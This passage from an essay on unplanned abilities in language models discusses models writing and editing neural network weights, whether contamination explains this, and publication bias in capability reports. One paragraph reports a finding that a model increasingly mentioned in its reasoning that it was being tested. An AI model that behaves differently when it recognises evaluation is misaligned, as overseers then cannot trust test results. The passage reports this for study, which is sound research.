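Two edits to Qwen brought out mathematical ability that the model already had. Qwen often got stuck in a loop until it ran out of room for an answer, and Astra's edit reduced the share of such failures from 93% to 33.1%. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026), the software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that Astra used a known method: it compared looping and non-looping texts, found the weights responsible and cut them down. Kundu got a similar improvement using Claude, whose edit mostly made Qwen's choice of words more random and changed how readily it wrote "Wait" or stopped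 reasoning.

The models seem to have borrowed methods in other cases too. All the successful control networks that Claude wrote or repaired for Kundu used textbook strategies. In one of the original experiments, Astra analysed a language model by multiplying certain weight matrices together. Elhage and others had published this technique, but the researchers hadn't mentioned it to Astra.

But Astra also succeeded on the altered Breakout games, so recall of particular solutions can't be the whole explanation. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, tested language models on 20 families of games that he had never published. The best model's networks succeeded in 56% of attempts on levels the model hadn't seen, while networks trained on the levels it had seen succeeded in at most 11%. *WeightBench* (2026) also treats success at writing control networks from scratch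 as evidence that contaminated training data isn't the only explanation. These results don't refute Barez, since a model can learn a method from published work and apply it to a new game.

Goworek and colleagues think the ability may be a side effect of other training, partly because outside researchers reported it before OpenAI did. That is weak evidence, because a company doesn't have to announce every skill it trains. Their comparison of older models is more useful. Claude Opus 5, released in July, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but the networks it wrote scored only about 31. Two months later, Astra's networks scored half to two-thirds as much as its programs. The models learned to write the strategy as code before they could write it as weights, as we would expect if the new skill grew out of programming.

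The timing is also relevant to Barez's explanation. Astra uses the same tokeniser as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two may share the same pretraining. If they do, both were pretrained on the same research papers, and something in Astra's later training must account for the improvement. Possible causes include reinforcement learning on long programming tasks and direct training on this kind of research. The shared tokeniser is only weak evidence, though, because developers can reuse a tokeniser for a completely new model.

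A developer could test Barez's explanation by training two copies of a model, one of them without papers and code about analysing networks, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. If the filtered copy could still write working networks, the human experiments wouldn't be necessary for the ability. Until somebody runs this test, the ability looks like a new use of known methods, and it is unknown whether OpenAI intended it.

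### What such reports leave out

As with Claude's cyber skill, outside tests that rule out luck and memorised answers can show that a model has an ability, but not how the ability developed, because there is no matching model with different training for comparison. Developers can get somewhat closer to explaining it by testing the same model at several points in its training.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that a model had become more likely to mention in its written reasoning that it was being tested. It did so 2% of the time early in a training run aimed at capabilities and 20.6% of the time later in the same run. The comparison does not show which part of the training caused the increase, or whether the model got better at recognising tests or only mentioned them more often.

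Undisclosed training data makes abilities look less planned than they are. Outsiders tend to count a skill as a surprise until the developer says it trained for it, which may never happen. In the chess case, the relevant disclosure came three months later in an appendix and described another model's training data.

People are also more likely to publish successes than failures. Suppose a model succeeds at an unusual task on 5% of attempts, and 20 people each try it once. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them succeeds, and whoever does is the most likely to post about it. Similarly, if users try 1,000 different unusual requests and 20 of them work, readers may see 20 surprising abilities and none of the 980 failures, and conclude that training generalises much more broadly than it does.

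Researchers can reduce this bias within a study. Takehi and colleagues reported their two failures. They also released complete logs, as Maier notes in *Weight-Space Programming* (2026), although some of their results rest on only three or four answers. Kundu wrote his grading rules before each experiment and repeated most of the tests several times. But researchers still choose which abilities to study, and they are more likely to choose ones that have already impressed somebody.

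Unplanned abilities may also be underreported. Some go unreported because nobody has looked for them, and a company may not disclose one that is dangerous or commercially valuable. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to how often training produces unplanned abilities. To get a better estimate, researchers would need to write a fixed list of unusual tasks before a model's release, test each new version on it, publish every failure, and search the training data for each task the model completes.
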